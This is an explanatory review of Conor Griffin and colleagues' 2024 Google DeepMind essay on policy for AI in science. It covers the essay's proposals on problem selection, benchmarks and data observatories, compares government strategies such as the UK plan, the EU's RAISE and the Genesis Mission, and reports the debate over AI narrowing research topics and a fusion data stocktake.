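# Conor Griffin's policy recommendations for accelerating scientific discovery with AI

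## The 2024 essay and its case for government action

Scientists use artificial intelligence (AI) to predict the shapes of proteins, forecast the weather, search for new materials and work through more research papers than any one person could read. Governments fund much of this research and hold much of the data, so they partly determine how quickly AI changes science. In November 2024, five people at Google DeepMind, Google's AI research laboratory, published an essay on what governments and research funders should do about AI in science.

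Conor Griffin, the first-named author, works on AI policy research and writes a newsletter called AI Policy Perspectives, according to BuzzRobot's *Seizing the AI Opportunity for Science by Google DeepMind*, the notice for an online talk about the essay. His co-authors are Don Wallace, Juan Mateos-Garcia, Hanna Schieve and Pushmeet Kohli. Kohli is Google DeepMind's Vice President of Science and Strategic Initiatives, so a senior figure on the scientific side also supports the recommendations.

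*A new golden age of discovery* (Griffin, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) is for people who make or influence science policy and funding decisions. It draws on more than two dozen interviews with outside experts and staff from DeepMind's own science projects. Griffin and colleagues acknowledge that they write from the perspective of a private laboratory, though they believe their case holds for the whole of science. Interviews with people whose projects worked can reveal what successful projects have in common, but they reveal much less about why others fail. DeepMind also stands to gain if governments build their science programmes around AI.

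### The argument

The 2024 essay begins with the claim that it takes more and more researchers to make a breakthrough and turn it into something useful. The scientific workforce in the United States has grown more than sevenfold over the past half-century. Over the same period, productivity growth has slowed in much of the world, and progress towards the United Nations' 2030 development goals is stalling. These figures suggest a problem but don't prove one, because productivity is a loose measure of scientific progress and also depends on factors such as investment and demographics. The essay also presents more direct evidence. The scientists who make transformative discoveries are increasingly old and concentrated at elite universities, and small teams, which are often better placed to come up with disruptive ideas, write a shrinking share of papers.

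Griffin and colleagues trace much of this to scale and complexity. Newcomers must master a body of knowledge that grows exponentially and splits into ever narrower specialisms, and the experiments scientists want to run are getting more elaborate. Deep learning, the technique behind most current AI, is well suited to both problems. A large neural network can process far more material than a person can, and it can find patterns that nobody has managed to express as equations.

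Protein structure prediction is the leading example. Determining a single protein's structure by x-ray crystallography, which infers the shape from how a crystal scatters x-rays, can take years and costs about $100,000, depending on the protein. DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts structures by computer, and a public database now offers 200 million of its predictions for free.

This comparison is striking, but it treats predictions as equivalent to measurements, and the authors themselves expect AI simulations to guide physical experiments more often than replace them. AlphaFold also learned from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of structures that other scientists had worked out by experiment. The archive was unusually good because journals would not publish a structure until its discoverers had deposited it there, and because professional curators set standards for the data. Without those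 decades of laboratory work and the well-enforced deposit rule, AlphaFold would have had very little to learn from. The example is therefore a better argument for public investment in experiments and shared data than for AI on its own.

Griffin and his co-authors conclude that the gains will not arrive by themselves. One in three postdoctoral researchers already used large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots) for routine tasks such as literature reviews, coding and editing. A much smaller share of scientists had built their research around AI, and some early uses had questionable impact. In May 2025 the co-authors had to remove a study of AI in materials science from their evidence because it had been discredited. They argue that policymakers can speed up the use of AI and steer it towards the areas where it matters most.

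Everyday use of AI in research has needed little help from policy. Science Business (2025) reported on an Elsevier survey of more than 3,000 researchers, in which 58% had used an AI tool for work, up from 37% a year earlier. But a slight majority said they would not use AI to come up with hypotheses or design experiments. A year after the essay, AI was still more widely accepted as an office assistant than as a research method, and the authors want policy to close that gap.

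The most contestable part of the argument is the diagnosis that science is slowing because of how much scientists can process. If the cause is instead what science rewards, better tools might produce more papers but no more breakthroughs. The essay comes close to granting this in its discussion of creativity, which suggests that the pressure to "publish or perish" and a homogeneous workforce may explain why disruptive ideas seem to be getting rarer. Deep learning does not fix either of those problems, so if this explanation is right, the essay's call for new kinds of research institution matters more than any of its recommendations about AI tools.

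### Opportunities, ingredients and proposals

The authors see five openings for AI: digesting and communicating knowledge; generating, extracting and annotating data; simulating and guiding experiments; modelling complex systems such as the weather or an economy; and finding solutions where there are too many possibilities to try. For example, a protein 400 amino acids long, with 20 standard choices at each position, has 20 to the power of 400 possible sequences, which is roughly a 1 followed by 520 zeros.

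What does a project need in order to exploit such an opening? The interviewees kept naming the same things, and the authors sorted them into nine ingredients:

1. Problem selection: picking a problem that is important and that suits AI.
2. Evaluations: tests of a model's performance that scientists in the field accept.
3. Compute: chips and computing time, plus the engineers who keep them running.
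4. Data: collecting, curating and storing it, and letting others use it.
5. Organisational design: a workable balance between direction from the top and freedom below.
6. Interdisciplinarity: teams whose members develop shared methods, instead of each sticking to their own discipline.
7. Adoption: making a finished model easy to use and marking clearly where it is uncertain.
8. Partnerships: deals between public and private bodies that settle early who owns and publishes what.
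9. Safety and responsibility: weighing a model's likely harms against its benefits.

The essay calls this list a "production function", an economics term for the relation between inputs and output. The list has no quantities, and the essay openly describes it as a toy model. It can't help a minister decide whether to spend the next million pounds on data or on chips. It is more useful as a checklist for spotting what a programme lacks.

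Griffin and colleagues first endorse some measures that others had already proposed. They want more research funding and trials of faster ways to distribute it. They back a dedicated body to advise governments on investment in compute, an idea they take from an independent British review. They also favour better rules for spin-outs (companies that grow out of university research) and support for well-run start-up incubators and fellowships. They then add four proposals of their own. They don't say which ingredients each proposal addresses, but the contents make this fairly clear.

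| Proposal | What it involves | Ingredients it mainly serves |
|---|---|---|
| Define the "Hilbert Problems" for AI in science | A public call for the most important problems suited to AI, with a global fund and competitions | Problem selection, evaluations, data |
| Make the world readable to scientists | A network of observatories to run "data stocktakes", rapid expert reviews of the data a field has and lacks | Data, partnerships |
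| Teach AI as the next scientific instrument | Introductory courses within reach of every postgraduate science student, then changes in schools and universities | Interdisciplinarity, adoption |
| Build evidence and experiment with new ways of organising science | Quick studies of who uses AI well and what stops others, and trials of new institutions | Organisational design, interdisciplinarity, adoption |

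Two ingredients, compute and safety, have no proposal of their own. Compute comes up only among the borrowed measures, and the policy part covers safety even less. When they describe the safety ingredient, the authors suggest evaluating a model's dangerous capabilities, or how much the model adds to its users' dangerous capabilities. In the four proposals, they call for research into whether AI is harming science and mention the government AI Safety Institutes as a model of foresight, but they do not ask governments or funders to pay for such evaluations or to require them.

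### The risks

Policy papers and surveys of scientists repeatedly raise five worries about AI in science: its effects on creativity, reliability, understanding, equity and the environment. The essay argues that AI can be a net benefit in all five areas. The reasoning is similar in each case: science already has serious problems there, which AI could ease as well as add to.

One concern about creativity is that scientists who consult the same models will drift towards the same ideas. In response, the essay cites examples of machine originality, such as the unorthodox move by DeepMind's AlphaGo program that stunned expert Go players. On reliability, it accepts that LLMs invent citations and might add to a flood of poor papers, but argues that AI can also help to catch errors and fraud. The *Science* journals, for example, have tried a tool that checks images.

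Scientists surveyed by the journal *Nature* named pattern matching at the expense of understanding as the biggest risk of using AI in science. The essay responds with a concrete example. One group searched AlphaFold's predicted structures and discovered an ancient member of the Cas13 family, proteins that show promise for editing RNA. The discovery challenged earlier assumptions about how the family evolved, so a model that offers no explanations itself still led researchers to a better one.

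The other two replies, on equity and the environment, are weaker. Griffin and his co-authors concede that a good outcome will be harder to reach on equity, because inequality runs through both the scientific workforce and its data. Cheap access to models helps somewhat. On the environment, they cite a 2021 estimate, made before the LLM boom, that large data centres produced 0.1 to 0.2% of global emissions. They also cite an internal DeepMind analysis, which found that determining fewer than ten protein structures by experiment takes about as much energy as the full training of AlphaFold 2. That comparison doesn't carry over to large language models, which take far more computing to train. Most of the environmental case depends on future savings from better batteries, more efficient chips and perhaps fusion power.

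So the essay claims only that AI could bring a net benefit. The authors seem to recognize this, since one question they want researchers to investigate is how much AI is actually helping or harming science in these respects.

### Other plans, and what came next

The 2024 essay stated that no country yet had a comprehensive strategy for AI in science. Several bodies have published plans or advice that are useful for comparison.

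The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, published *Science in the age of AI* in 2024. The report makes recommendations but has no budget. Griffin and colleagues cite the Society among the bodies that had recognised the opportunity. The Tony Blair Institute, the former prime minister's think tank, also offers advice without a budget in *A New National Purpose: Accelerating UK Science in the Age of AI*. That paper calls Britain's performance at the highest levels of AI research "underwhelming" and urges bold investment in data, tools and talent.

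In *A European Strategy for Artificial Intelligence in Science* (2025), dated 8 October, the European Commission promised €108 million for the pilot of RAISE, a "virtual institute" that is to pool talent, data, computing power and funding across the continent. It also set aside up to €600 million, more than five times the sum for the pilot, to give scientists and start-ups access to very large computing centres. Griffin and colleagues have no proposal of their own for computing power. The Commission also plans to double yearly spending on AI of all kinds in Horizon Europe, its research programme, to over €3 billion.

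The UK government's *AI for Science Strategy* followed on 20 November 2025. It contains 15 actions and provides up to £137 million, out of the £2 billion that the government is investing in its wider AI plan between 2026 and 2030. Ministers chose five priority fields: engineering biology, fusion energy, materials science, medical research and quantum technologies.

In the United States, President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a national programme on AI for science, by executive order in the same month. It began at the Department of Energy and then spread across the government. According to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026), by July 2026 federal commitments exceeded $5 billion, over 15 agencies were to contribute, and the Energy Secretary announced 278 selected projects.

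The 2024 statement was probably right, though that depends heavily on what "comprehensive" means. The European Commission wrote in its strategy that the US, China, Japan and the UK had all launched national initiatives on AI in science, and the documents it cites for China and the US are older than the essay. But the Chinese document concerns a ministry's programme for basic disciplines and the American one is a report from President Biden's science advisers, so neither amounts to a full strategy. Opinions also differed within the Commission. Science Business reported that in early November 2025 Maria Cristina Russo, a director in the Commission's research department, told a conference that the US and China had no strategy or dedicated actions for AI in science. Trump signed the Genesis order later that month.

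The statement is now out of date. The British strategy is closest in form to what the essay proposed: it covers data, compute and people, sets timebound "missions", and pays for research into how AI is changing science. RAISE is harder to call a strategy. Nathan Benaich, an investor who co-writes an annual report on the state of AI, told Science Business that he had sat through three sessions on it and still had no idea what it was in concrete terms. Much of the money may not reach projects until 2028 or 2029. The Genesis Mission has the most money, more than twenty times the British sum, and broader aims, which include speeding up the design of nuclear weapon components. These initiatives don't establish that the essay influenced any government, as others were making similar arguments at the time, some of them earlier.

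Google and Google DeepMind have continued to write for the same readers. Google published a policy paper on AI in science in February 2025. In *Science Needs AI Data Stocktakes*, from April 2026, Griffin, Wallace and Brown (2026) tried out the stocktake idea on fusion energy, interviewing 25 experts and drawing up eight projects for funders. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), from July, deals with AI agents, which are systems built on language models that plan and carry out multi-step tasks. It names no authors. Some of its writers say they worked on the fusion stocktake, so Griffin may well be among them, but that isn't enough to credit him with the paper.

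In the first essay, published in 2024, Griffin and colleagues thought that AI assistants made a relatively small contribution to a narrow range of scientific tasks. By July 2026, less than two years later, Google DeepMind was warning that agents had made hypotheses easy to generate in large numbers, and that scientists lacked the laboratories and time to test them.

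## Choosing scientific problems and measuring progress on them

When hypotheses are plentiful and laboratory time is scarce, a lot depends on which problems scientists choose and how soon they can tell an idea isn't working. Griffin and colleagues list problem selection and evaluation first among their nine ingredients, and their "Hilbert Problems" proposal would create a public programme for both.

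### What makes a good problem for AI

DeepMind's science team first considers how important a problem is. Demis Hassabis, the company's chief executive, pictures science as a tree of knowledge and looks for "root node problems", basic problems whose solution would open whole new branches of research. Griffin and his co-authors give protein structure prediction and quantum chemistry as examples. The idea is easy to apply to AlphaFold in hindsight but much harder to apply in advance, because nobody yet knows what research a solution will lead to.

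The team then asks whether AI suits the problem. It looks for problems with a huge number of possible answers, a large amount of data and a clear objective function, which is a score for how good a model's answer is. Protein structure prediction had all three. A chain of amino acids could fold in an astronomical number of ways, the Protein Data Bank held 172,816 structures by 2020 according to the UK government, and scientists could score a prediction by comparing it with the measured shape.

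Whether a problem is "AI-shaped" can change as missing data, tools or methods become available, so any list of such problems will need regular revision. DeepMind wanted to use AI to control plasma, the super-hot matter inside a fusion reactor, but had little training data. It worked around the shortage using a fast and accurate simulator that its partners at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology Lausanne had just developed, along with a new algorithm for learning by trial and error. Hassabis had heard about protein folding as a student, from a friend obsessed with it, many years before AlphaFold.

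Darío Gil, who leads the Genesis Mission, uses a criterion that is easier to check. Zhang (2026), in *DOE Prepares Scientific Challenges for Genesis Mission*, reported that Gil looks for "good data scaling laws", meaning a model keeps improving as its developers make it larger and train it on more data. A team can look for this pattern in small models before it pays for a large one. But the criterion favours fields already rich in data. Gil praised a physics model at Brookhaven National Laboratory whose developers had 300 petabytes of data from a particle collider.

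The last step is to set the right level of difficulty. The experts the authors interviewed said that a good problem statement often allows for intermediate results. If the problem is too hard, every attempt fails in the same way and the team can't tell which of its ideas were better. The authors acknowledge that getting this right takes intuition and experimentation. It also conflicts with the search for root nodes, since fundamental problems tend to be the ones everyone has failed to solve so far. The usual solution is to keep the ambitious goal and find a way to measure partial progress towards it.

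### Measuring progress

DeepMind's weather forecasting team measured its progress in stages. It began with a simple "progress metric" covering a few important variables, such as surface temperature, and repeatedly adjusted its model to improve that score. Once the model was good enough, the team tested it on more than 1,300 metrics, based on the scorecard of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. A simple metric gives quick feedback during development, and the broader test makes it harder for a model to score well by predicting only a few variables accurately.

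Even 1,300 metrics can reward the wrong thing. The team knew from earlier work about the "double penalty", which counts the error twice when a forecast puts a storm in slightly the wrong place. In an invented example, a storm drops 10 millimetres of rain on one of ten squares on a map and the other nine stay dry. A forecast's score is the sum of its squared errors, so lower is better.

| Forecast | Calculation | Total error |
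|---|---|---|
| 10 mm on the neighbouring square | 10² for the missed storm + 10² for the false one | 200 |
| No rain anywhere | 10² for the missed storm | 100 |
| 1 mm on every square | 9² for the storm square + 1² for each of nine dry squares | 90 |

The useless forecast of drizzle gets the best score, and the forecast that would have warned people about a storm gets the worst. A model trained on such a score will learn to make blurry forecasts.

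For this reason the team also checked the forecasts on tasks that people care about, such as predicting the track of a cyclone or the strength of an "atmospheric river", a narrow band of moisture that can cause floods. Griffin and his co-authors also cite Hurricane Beryl, for which DeepMind's model predicted landfall in Texas seven days ahead. Other models first predicted landfall in Mexico and switched to Texas only three days before the storm arrived. One hurricane picked out afterwards is weak evidence, so the systematic tests on cyclone tracks deserve more weight.

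Griffin and his co-authors think the most useful evaluations come from a scientific community, or at least have its support. They regard the Critical Assessment of protein Structure Prediction (CASP), which John Moult and Krzysztof Fidelis founded in 1994, as the gold standard. Every two years, research groups predict the shapes of proteins whose structures other scientists have determined by experiment but not yet released, so every group faces the same test and none can look up the answers. AlphaFold did well in 2018, and in 2020 its successor came close to experimental accuracy. By then CASP had been running for 26 years, and Griffin and his co-authors concede that it would be hard to replicate quickly.

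Most benchmarks don't have a steady supply of unseen answers. Publishing a benchmark lets other researchers use, criticise and improve it, which helps to win the field's trust. But the questions and answers may then leak into the training data of later models, and a high score may show only that a model has seen the test before. Griffin and his co-authors see no perfect solution. They want new public benchmarks released regularly, and suggest trying independent assessors, more competitions and having scientists probe models in open-ended ways. CASP largely avoids this trade-off by publishing its questions while the answers are still secret, but this works only as long as laboratories keep producing new results.

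The British government has taken up this part of the agenda in its AI for Science Strategy, which promises support for "CASP-style" benchmarks in other fields and suggests one for the materials in fusion power plants. That benchmark would test models against reliable data on nanoscale defects. The strategy doesn't say how many benchmarks the government will fund or by when.

To assess the risk of biological weapons, Griffin and colleagues prefer to test whether an AI model has dangerous capabilities, or how much "uplift", meaning extra capability, it gives its users. Many AI safety evaluations instead list content that a model should not produce and measure how well it complies. Griffin and colleagues accept this method for problems such as inaccurate answers, but doubt that it works for biological weapons, because the same knowledge can serve a vaccine developer and an attacker. Lists also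 tend to cover what has caused harm before, such as viruses from past outbreaks, so they can miss new dangers.

This is a better question, but the answer is harder to act on. A developer can train a model to refuse the items on a list, but if a test shows that a model helps people plan laboratory experiments, someone still has to decide whether that is good or bad. The authors say this depends on who might misuse the model and who controls access to it. They also want safety assessments to weigh benefits in the same area and to state how certain and how distant each effect is. Because such evaluations are difficult, they recommend that the research community develop them together, rather than each laboratory working alone.

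### The "Hilbert Problems" proposal

Griffin and his co-authors propose a public call for scientific problems suited to AI, similar to the 23 unsolved problems that the German mathematician David Hilbert published in 1900, which shaped much of the following century's mathematics. Policymakers, AI laboratories and science funders would launch the call, and a global fund would support it. The essay suggested doing this around international events such as the AI Action Summit, held in Paris in February 2025.

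The best submissions could become competitions, supported by new datasets, evaluation methods and benchmarks. Griffin and his co-authors also propose an AI for Science Olympiad to attract talented young people. Co-author Pushmeet Kohli made a similar case to British readers in PoliticsHome's *How artificial intelligence can transform the UK's leadership of scientific discovery*, urging them to set clear, ambitious goals modelled on AlphaFold.

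Each submission would have to explain why the problem is important, why it suits modern AI, why others may neglect it, what data is missing, and how to evaluate progress in the near term. The proposal draws on Hilbert's prestige, but he set no such requirements. They make it more like a grant application than his list of problems, and more practical.

In their 2026 fusion stocktake, Griffin and colleagues propose a competition to predict plasma disruptions, the sudden failures that frequently end fusion experiments. The table below draws on the stocktake to illustrate what an entry might look like, although they did not write the proposal as a Hilbert submission.

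| Field | Illustrative answer for plasma disruptions |
|---|---|
| Importance | Disruptions damage machines and are one of the biggest obstacles to a fusion power plant. |
| Fit with AI | Models can already predict past disruptions with high accuracy. Doing so for future ones on more powerful machines, early enough to stop them, remains an open problem. |
| Neglect | Scientists face constant pressure to start the next experiment, which leaves little time to check and label old data. Many companies don't share theirs. |
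| Missing data | Researchers may have only a few hundred or a few thousand well-checked test runs, often from a single machine. |
| Near-term evaluation | Entrants predict disruptions in new experiments. Separate contests test whether a model copes with little data, works on different reactors, gives enough warning and sheds light on causes. |

The last row is the strongest. New experiments provide a blind test much like CASP's, because the answers don't exist when the entrants submit their models. The separate contests also guard against a misleading headline score. If one run in ten ended in a disruption, a model that never gave a warning would be right 90% of the time without helping to prevent any disruptions. A correct warning that arrives too late wouldn't help prevent one either.

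Two parts of the entry are less convincing. The contest on causes has no obvious score, so it lacks one of the features of an AI-shaped problem. The problem is also hardly neglected, since the stocktake mentions earlier competitions and existing research. Researchers do neglect the dull work of preparing shared data and testing models on machines other than their own. The stocktake suggests paying for dedicated runs on MAST-U, a British fusion machine, to see how models handle difficult cases. That is a sensible use of public money, because no single research group has much reason to pay for a test that benefits everyone.

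The essay doesn't say how large the global fund should be, who would contribute, or who would choose between a problem in fusion and one in ecology. Asking whether a problem is neglected could help with that choice. AI companies already have reasons to pursue famous problems. DeepMind, for example, had used AI to make progress on the cap set problem, a well-known question in mathematics, without any public list. If famous problems filled the list, taxpayers might fund work that companies would have done anyway, and a problem might be solved before the first grant arrived. Public money would achieve more on important problems that bring little profit or prestige.

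### Lists drawn up by governments

The Genesis Mission also has a list of challenges, but this one began with an executive order. Trump's order told the Department of Energy to identify at least 20 challenges within about two months, in six areas including biotechnology, critical materials and nuclear energy. The department published the list in February in *Energy Department Announces 26 Genesis Mission Science and Technology Challenges* (2026), which describes nine of the 26.

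Some of the nine have a measurable aim. One aims to make decisions about the power grid 20 to 100 times faster and to improve the cost and reliability of electricity by up to 10%. Another aims to cut the time needed to develop new materials from decades to months. Others are infrastructure projects or industrial policy. Digitising eight decades of nuclear research may be very useful, but it is a data project, and "Recentering Microelectronics in America" is not a scientific problem that anyone could submit a solution to.

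Britain began with a single "mission", which is to be able to develop trial-ready drugs within 100 days by the year 2030. It focuses on work before clinical trials, such as finding a target in the body and designing a molecule that binds to it. The government planned to select a few more missions in 2026 after consulting academia, industry, learned academies and funders. This process involves more people than an executive order does, but it is not an open call.

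The British target has a number and a deadline, but the mission statement doesn't say when the 100 days begin or how many drugs must meet the limit. One drug for a well-understood disease would be a much smaller achievement than a process that works for most diseases. CASP didn't have this problem because its organisers defined the test before anybody entered.

The British strategy cites the 2024 essay for the claim that AI-centred discovery could transform scientific productivity, and it proposes training researchers who can identify "AI-shaped problems". The citation does not prove that the idea of missions came from DeepMind. Both governments already control laboratories, data and budgets, which gives them an advantage over the essay's global fund, but an open call would be better at finding problems that officials have never heard of.

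### Does AI draw scientists to data-rich topics?

One objection to all these lists is that funders who prefer problems with plenty of data may pull scientists towards questions that are easy for AI and away from more important ones. Economists call this a "streetlight effect", after the man who looks for his keys under a streetlight because he can see there. The 2024 essay mentions this danger and recommends continued support for exploratory research and research without AI.

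In the *Nature* paper *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues looked for this effect in 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They trained a language model to judge from a paper's title and abstract whether the research used AI. When checked against the judgement of human experts, the model scored 0.875, where 1 means no errors. It classified 310,957 papers, or 0.75% of the total, as using AI.

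Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times more papers than those who didn't, received 4.84 times more citations and became project leaders 1.37 years earlier. To compare the range of topics, the researchers turned each paper into a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They took batches of papers and measured the distance from the centre of each batch to its farthest paper. The typical distance was 4.63% shorter for AI papers than for non-AI papers. Papers that cited the same AI paper were 22% less likely to engage with one another than papers that cited the same non-AI paper.

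The availability of data seemed to matter a great deal in explaining why the AI papers were closer together. Hao and his co-authors found almost no link with how topical a subject was or how much priority funders gave it. They worry that scientists will neglect questions about the origins of natural phenomena, where data is necessarily scarce.

The study's summary overstates the evidence when it claims that AI "shrinks" the range of topics scientists study. The researchers compared AI papers with other papers, but did not show that science as a whole had become narrower. AI papers make up less than 1% of the total, so they could hardly have had that effect on their own. The researchers also acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause and effect.

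Henry Farrell, a political scientist who has written with James Evans, one of the study's authors, took the argument further in *AI is great for scientists. Perhaps it's not so great for science*. Farrell writes about large language models, which the study mostly does not cover. Scientists need publications to get jobs, and journals reject most of what they receive. When someone finds a type of paper that journals accept, others copy it, and it becomes a genre. Language models are very good at reproducing genres, so Farrell expects them to produce more papers on already popular questions. His main example is the survey experiment in political science. He describes the theory as far from complete, and the mechanism, though plausible, still needs to be tested.

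Griffin disputed the study in a reply to Farrell. He argued that its language model picks out papers that share technical terms such as "neural network", so they are bound to look more alike when another model compares their wording. This criticism is serious because both models use the same titles and abstracts. Griffin also noted that the study misses scientists who use AI predictions without mentioning them in the abstract. The study found that an AI paper and the papers citing it covered a 3.46% wider range of topics than their non-AI equivalents, which could mean that AI research produces tools useful in many areas.

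Griffin also argues, less persuasively, that AI papers will naturally cover a narrower range because AI suits only some areas of research. That may well be true, but it doesn't remove the worry, because ambitious scientists have a reason to move into those areas if AI brings large career rewards there.

Griffin gave AlphaFold as a counterexample. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025) found in *AI in Science* that scientists who built on AlphaFold 2 submitted experimental protein structures at a rate 45 to 49% higher than a baseline for structural biology, and that these structures were more often unlike known ones. Griffin disclosed that DeepMind funded the work. The Innovation Growth Lab, which carried it out, says it kept full control of the methods and the report. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson write that they cannot rule out streetlight effects across science.

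Later studies support Griffin on proteins. *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers* (Sun, Choi and Yin, 2026) examined 245,396 structures in the Protein Data Bank. The share of projects' structures that were new to the archive had been falling by 1.2 percentage points a year before AlphaFold 2, and the decline stopped after its release. The change was strongest where AlphaFold made high-confidence predictions and among papers that cited it, which makes a coincidence less likely. The 2024 essay thanks Yin, among others, for comments or insights, so the study is not the work of a complete outsider.

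Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, found that basic research on proteins with no earlier structural information rose by 15 to 40% relative to research on proteins that already had a structure. They saw no such shift in early drug development, so solving this root node problem has led to new work in basic biology but not yet in medicine. They also found that the overall rate of experimental structure determination had hardly changed, which is hard to reconcile with the 45 to 49% increase among AlphaFold's users. Perhaps the most productive laboratories adopted AlphaFold first, although Ampudia Vicente and Richardson tried to allow for this by matching researchers with similar histories.

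Farrell replied to Griffin that the *Nature* study criticises how scientists use AI now, and does not claim that AI must always weaken discovery. Farrell thinks language models speed up existing trends in how science hands out jobs and credit. Griffin agreed. Their remaining disagreement is mostly about how likely scientists are to use AI well under present incentives. AlphaFold cannot settle that, because it is a specialised tool for one well-defined task.

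Sun and his co-authors distinguish helpful cases from harmful ones by comparing a project's chance of success with an AI tool to its chance without it. If the tool helps most on familiar subjects, unfamiliar ones become less attractive by comparison, and scientists crowd into the same areas. If it helps most where little is known, scientists have more reason to work there. Funders could add a question to the five in the Hilbert call, asking whether the model helps more with familiar cases or unfamiliar ones. In the fusion example, the contest to predict disruptions across different reactors would begin to answer it.

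## Data, computing power and laboratories

Griffin and colleagues think that in most of science, data is missing, incomplete, badly organised or inaccessible. Fusion researchers, for example, have surprisingly few good records of past plasma disruptions, which any contest to predict disruptions would need. The 2024 essay by Griffin and colleagues therefore treats data as infrastructure that people have to build, maintain and update over many years. A three-year grant can pay for a dataset, but someone still has to store it and correct its errors after the grant ends.

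Griffin argued for public funding in the same month, speaking to a group of British parliamentarians without the co-authors. Griffin advised policymakers to work backwards from successful projects to the conditions behind them (All-Party Parliamentary Group on Artificial Intelligence, 2024). Many of those conditions, including datasets, come from public investment.

### Planned and unplanned datasets

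Some datasets start with a government decision. In 2012 the Obama administration launched the Materials Project to map known and predicted materials, and DeepMind later used the project's data to predict 2.2 million new crystals. Simulations suggest that 380,000 of these would be stable at low temperatures, which makes them candidates for new materials.

Other datasets start with one determined researcher. Daniel MacArthur, then at the Broad Institute, led the development of gnomAD, a catalogue of human genetic variants. DeepMind drew on it for AlphaMissense, a model that covers the 71 million possible single-letter changes in human DNA that alter a protein. The model classifies 89% of these changes as likely harmful or likely benign.

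Griffin and colleagues conclude that funders should back both kinds, because it is hard to predict which data will matter. They chose their examples from datasets that had already proved useful, so the examples don't show how many others nobody used. The examples are still a good reason not to spend a whole budget on a central list of datasets.

The Protein Data Bank needed curators to make its data usable, as well as the journals' deposit rule. Genomics shows why the rule alone would not have been enough. Many genomics researchers must deposit raw sequencing data in the Sequence Read Archive, but standards vary so much that others often have to reprocess the data before they can combine it.

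The UK government agrees that the Protein Data Bank was important, and its AI for Science Strategy states that materials science, fluid dynamics and neuroscience have no AlphaFold because they have no such archive. That explanation is too simple, since protein researchers also had a clear way to score predictions and a regular blind test. Even with an excellent archive of brain recordings, neuroscientists would still need to decide what a model of the brain should predict.

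### The proposal for Data Observatories

The 2024 essay recommends that its "AI for Science Data Observatories" form an international network with long-term funding. They would start with the stocktakes, in which each expert team would look for datasets that need better quality control and for good datasets that scientists can't use, such as biodiversity records with restrictive licences.

A stocktake could also include a "wish list" of data that nobody has yet collected or made usable. DeepMind has funded one such exercise by the organisation Climate Change AI. DeepMind's own analysis suggests that fewer than 7% of papers in key environmental fields use AI.

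Governments would then make a named organisation accountable for acting on each stocktake, and give it the power to do so. This is probably the most important step, because experts can produce lists of missing data much faster than anyone can fill the gaps. The essay doesn't say what should happen if the organisation fails.

The observatories would also plan new databases, including who would store and maintain them. Laboratories throw away the results of some valuable experiments. Griffin and colleagues want secure databases for these results and want funders to make depositing them a condition of public money. They also want publicly funded research to be open by default where possible, so that scientists can use language models to turn published papers into structured data.

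The deposit condition is modeled on the Protein Data Bank but would be harder to enforce. A journal editor can see which structure a paper describes and check that it is in the archive, but a funder often doesn't know which experiments a laboratory ran, especially the ones that failed. Data from failed experiments is useful because a model trained only on successes learns little about what doesn't work. But scientists have few reasons to write up failures, and without inspections or paid help, they might deposit a lot of hasty, unusable files.

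### Fusion as a test case

For the fusion stocktake, Griffin and colleagues focused on Britain and on reactors that hold plasma in place with magnets. Through 25 interviews, they found problems with three kinds of data.

| Kind of data | What it contains | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental | Sensor readings from test runs | There is plenty of raw data, but scientists have checked and labelled little of it. Runs are expensive, so teams favour settings that are unlikely to fail, and the data covers a narrow range of conditions. Each facility defines and stores its variables differently. |
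| Simulation | Results from physics programs | Scientists usually run a program to answer one narrow question. Training an AI model takes many runs across a wide range of settings, and there is no standard method for producing them and no obvious place to store them. |
| "Dark data" | Logbook notes, equipment faults and undocumented know-how | Much of it lacks labels, intellectual property rights restrict access, and scientists don't yet know how to fit it into their daily work. |

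The simulation data matters because a detailed simulation can take weeks, even on a supercomputer. Once scientists have run it enough times, they can use the results to train a "surrogate", an AI model that imitates the simulation in a fraction of the time. Dark data, such as a logbook, might show that a strange reading came from a broken sensor, which would stop a model from treating the reading as a real physical effect.

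The stocktake traces these problems to three "debts" that have built up over decades. Laboratories built up the technical debt by spending their money on getting complicated machines to work and neglecting software and data. The bureaucratic debt is a tangle of owners, embargoes and conflicting access rules. The third debt is human and cultural. The field has too few software engineers and data specialists, and some scientists fear that outsiders will misuse untidy data or criticise them for releasing it.

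The Joint European Torus (JET), a fusion machine in Oxfordshire that ran for 40 years until 2023, has all three problems. Most of its data is raw and unchecked, and many insights are in logbooks. Ownership is the hardest problem. Euratom, the EU's nuclear research community, sponsored and funded JET. EUROfusion, a network of European laboratories, managed the science, and the UK Atomic Energy Authority (UKAEA) ran the machine. Releasing the data may require all of them to agree.

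The JET data, which one expert called a "stranded asset", is inaccessible mainly to outsiders. After UKAEA spent a year validating data from the 2022 and 2023 experiments, more than 300 EUROfusion scientists could analyse it, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *JET fusion findings to advance future tokamaks*. EUROfusion's *JET's final fusion campaigns set a new energy record* reports that the results are already helping to test predictive models. But if data from two years of experiments took a year to validate, cleaning up the whole archive would be a very large job.

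A technical plan for sharing the data already exists. *An open data service for supporting research in machine learning* proposes a single system for JET and two other British machines, MAST and its successor MAST-U. So the main obstacles are permission and labour. The rules differ even between the two smaller machines, because they have different funders. Britain's main research funder, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), paid for MAST and has strong open-data requirements, while the energy department, which pays for MAST-U, does not have the same policies.

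The stocktake recommends eight projects, which funders could carry out within one or two years:

1. Add MAST-U to the existing open archive of MAST data, with at least five data engineers for two years.
2. Make at least 30% of JET's experimental data open by 2028.
3. Hold the competition to predict plasma disruptions.
4. Expand a UKAEA platform on which experts label data with AI's help, and train models to do more of the labelling.
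5. Modernise important simulation programs so that they run on current AI chips, then release them with a plan for maintenance.
6. Pay small teams to build well-documented surrogates for slow simulations and publish the training data.
7. Have experts watch and correct an AI agent as it runs a simulation program, and record the know-how this reveals.
8. Create "Fusion-Bench", a test of how well language models understand fusion.

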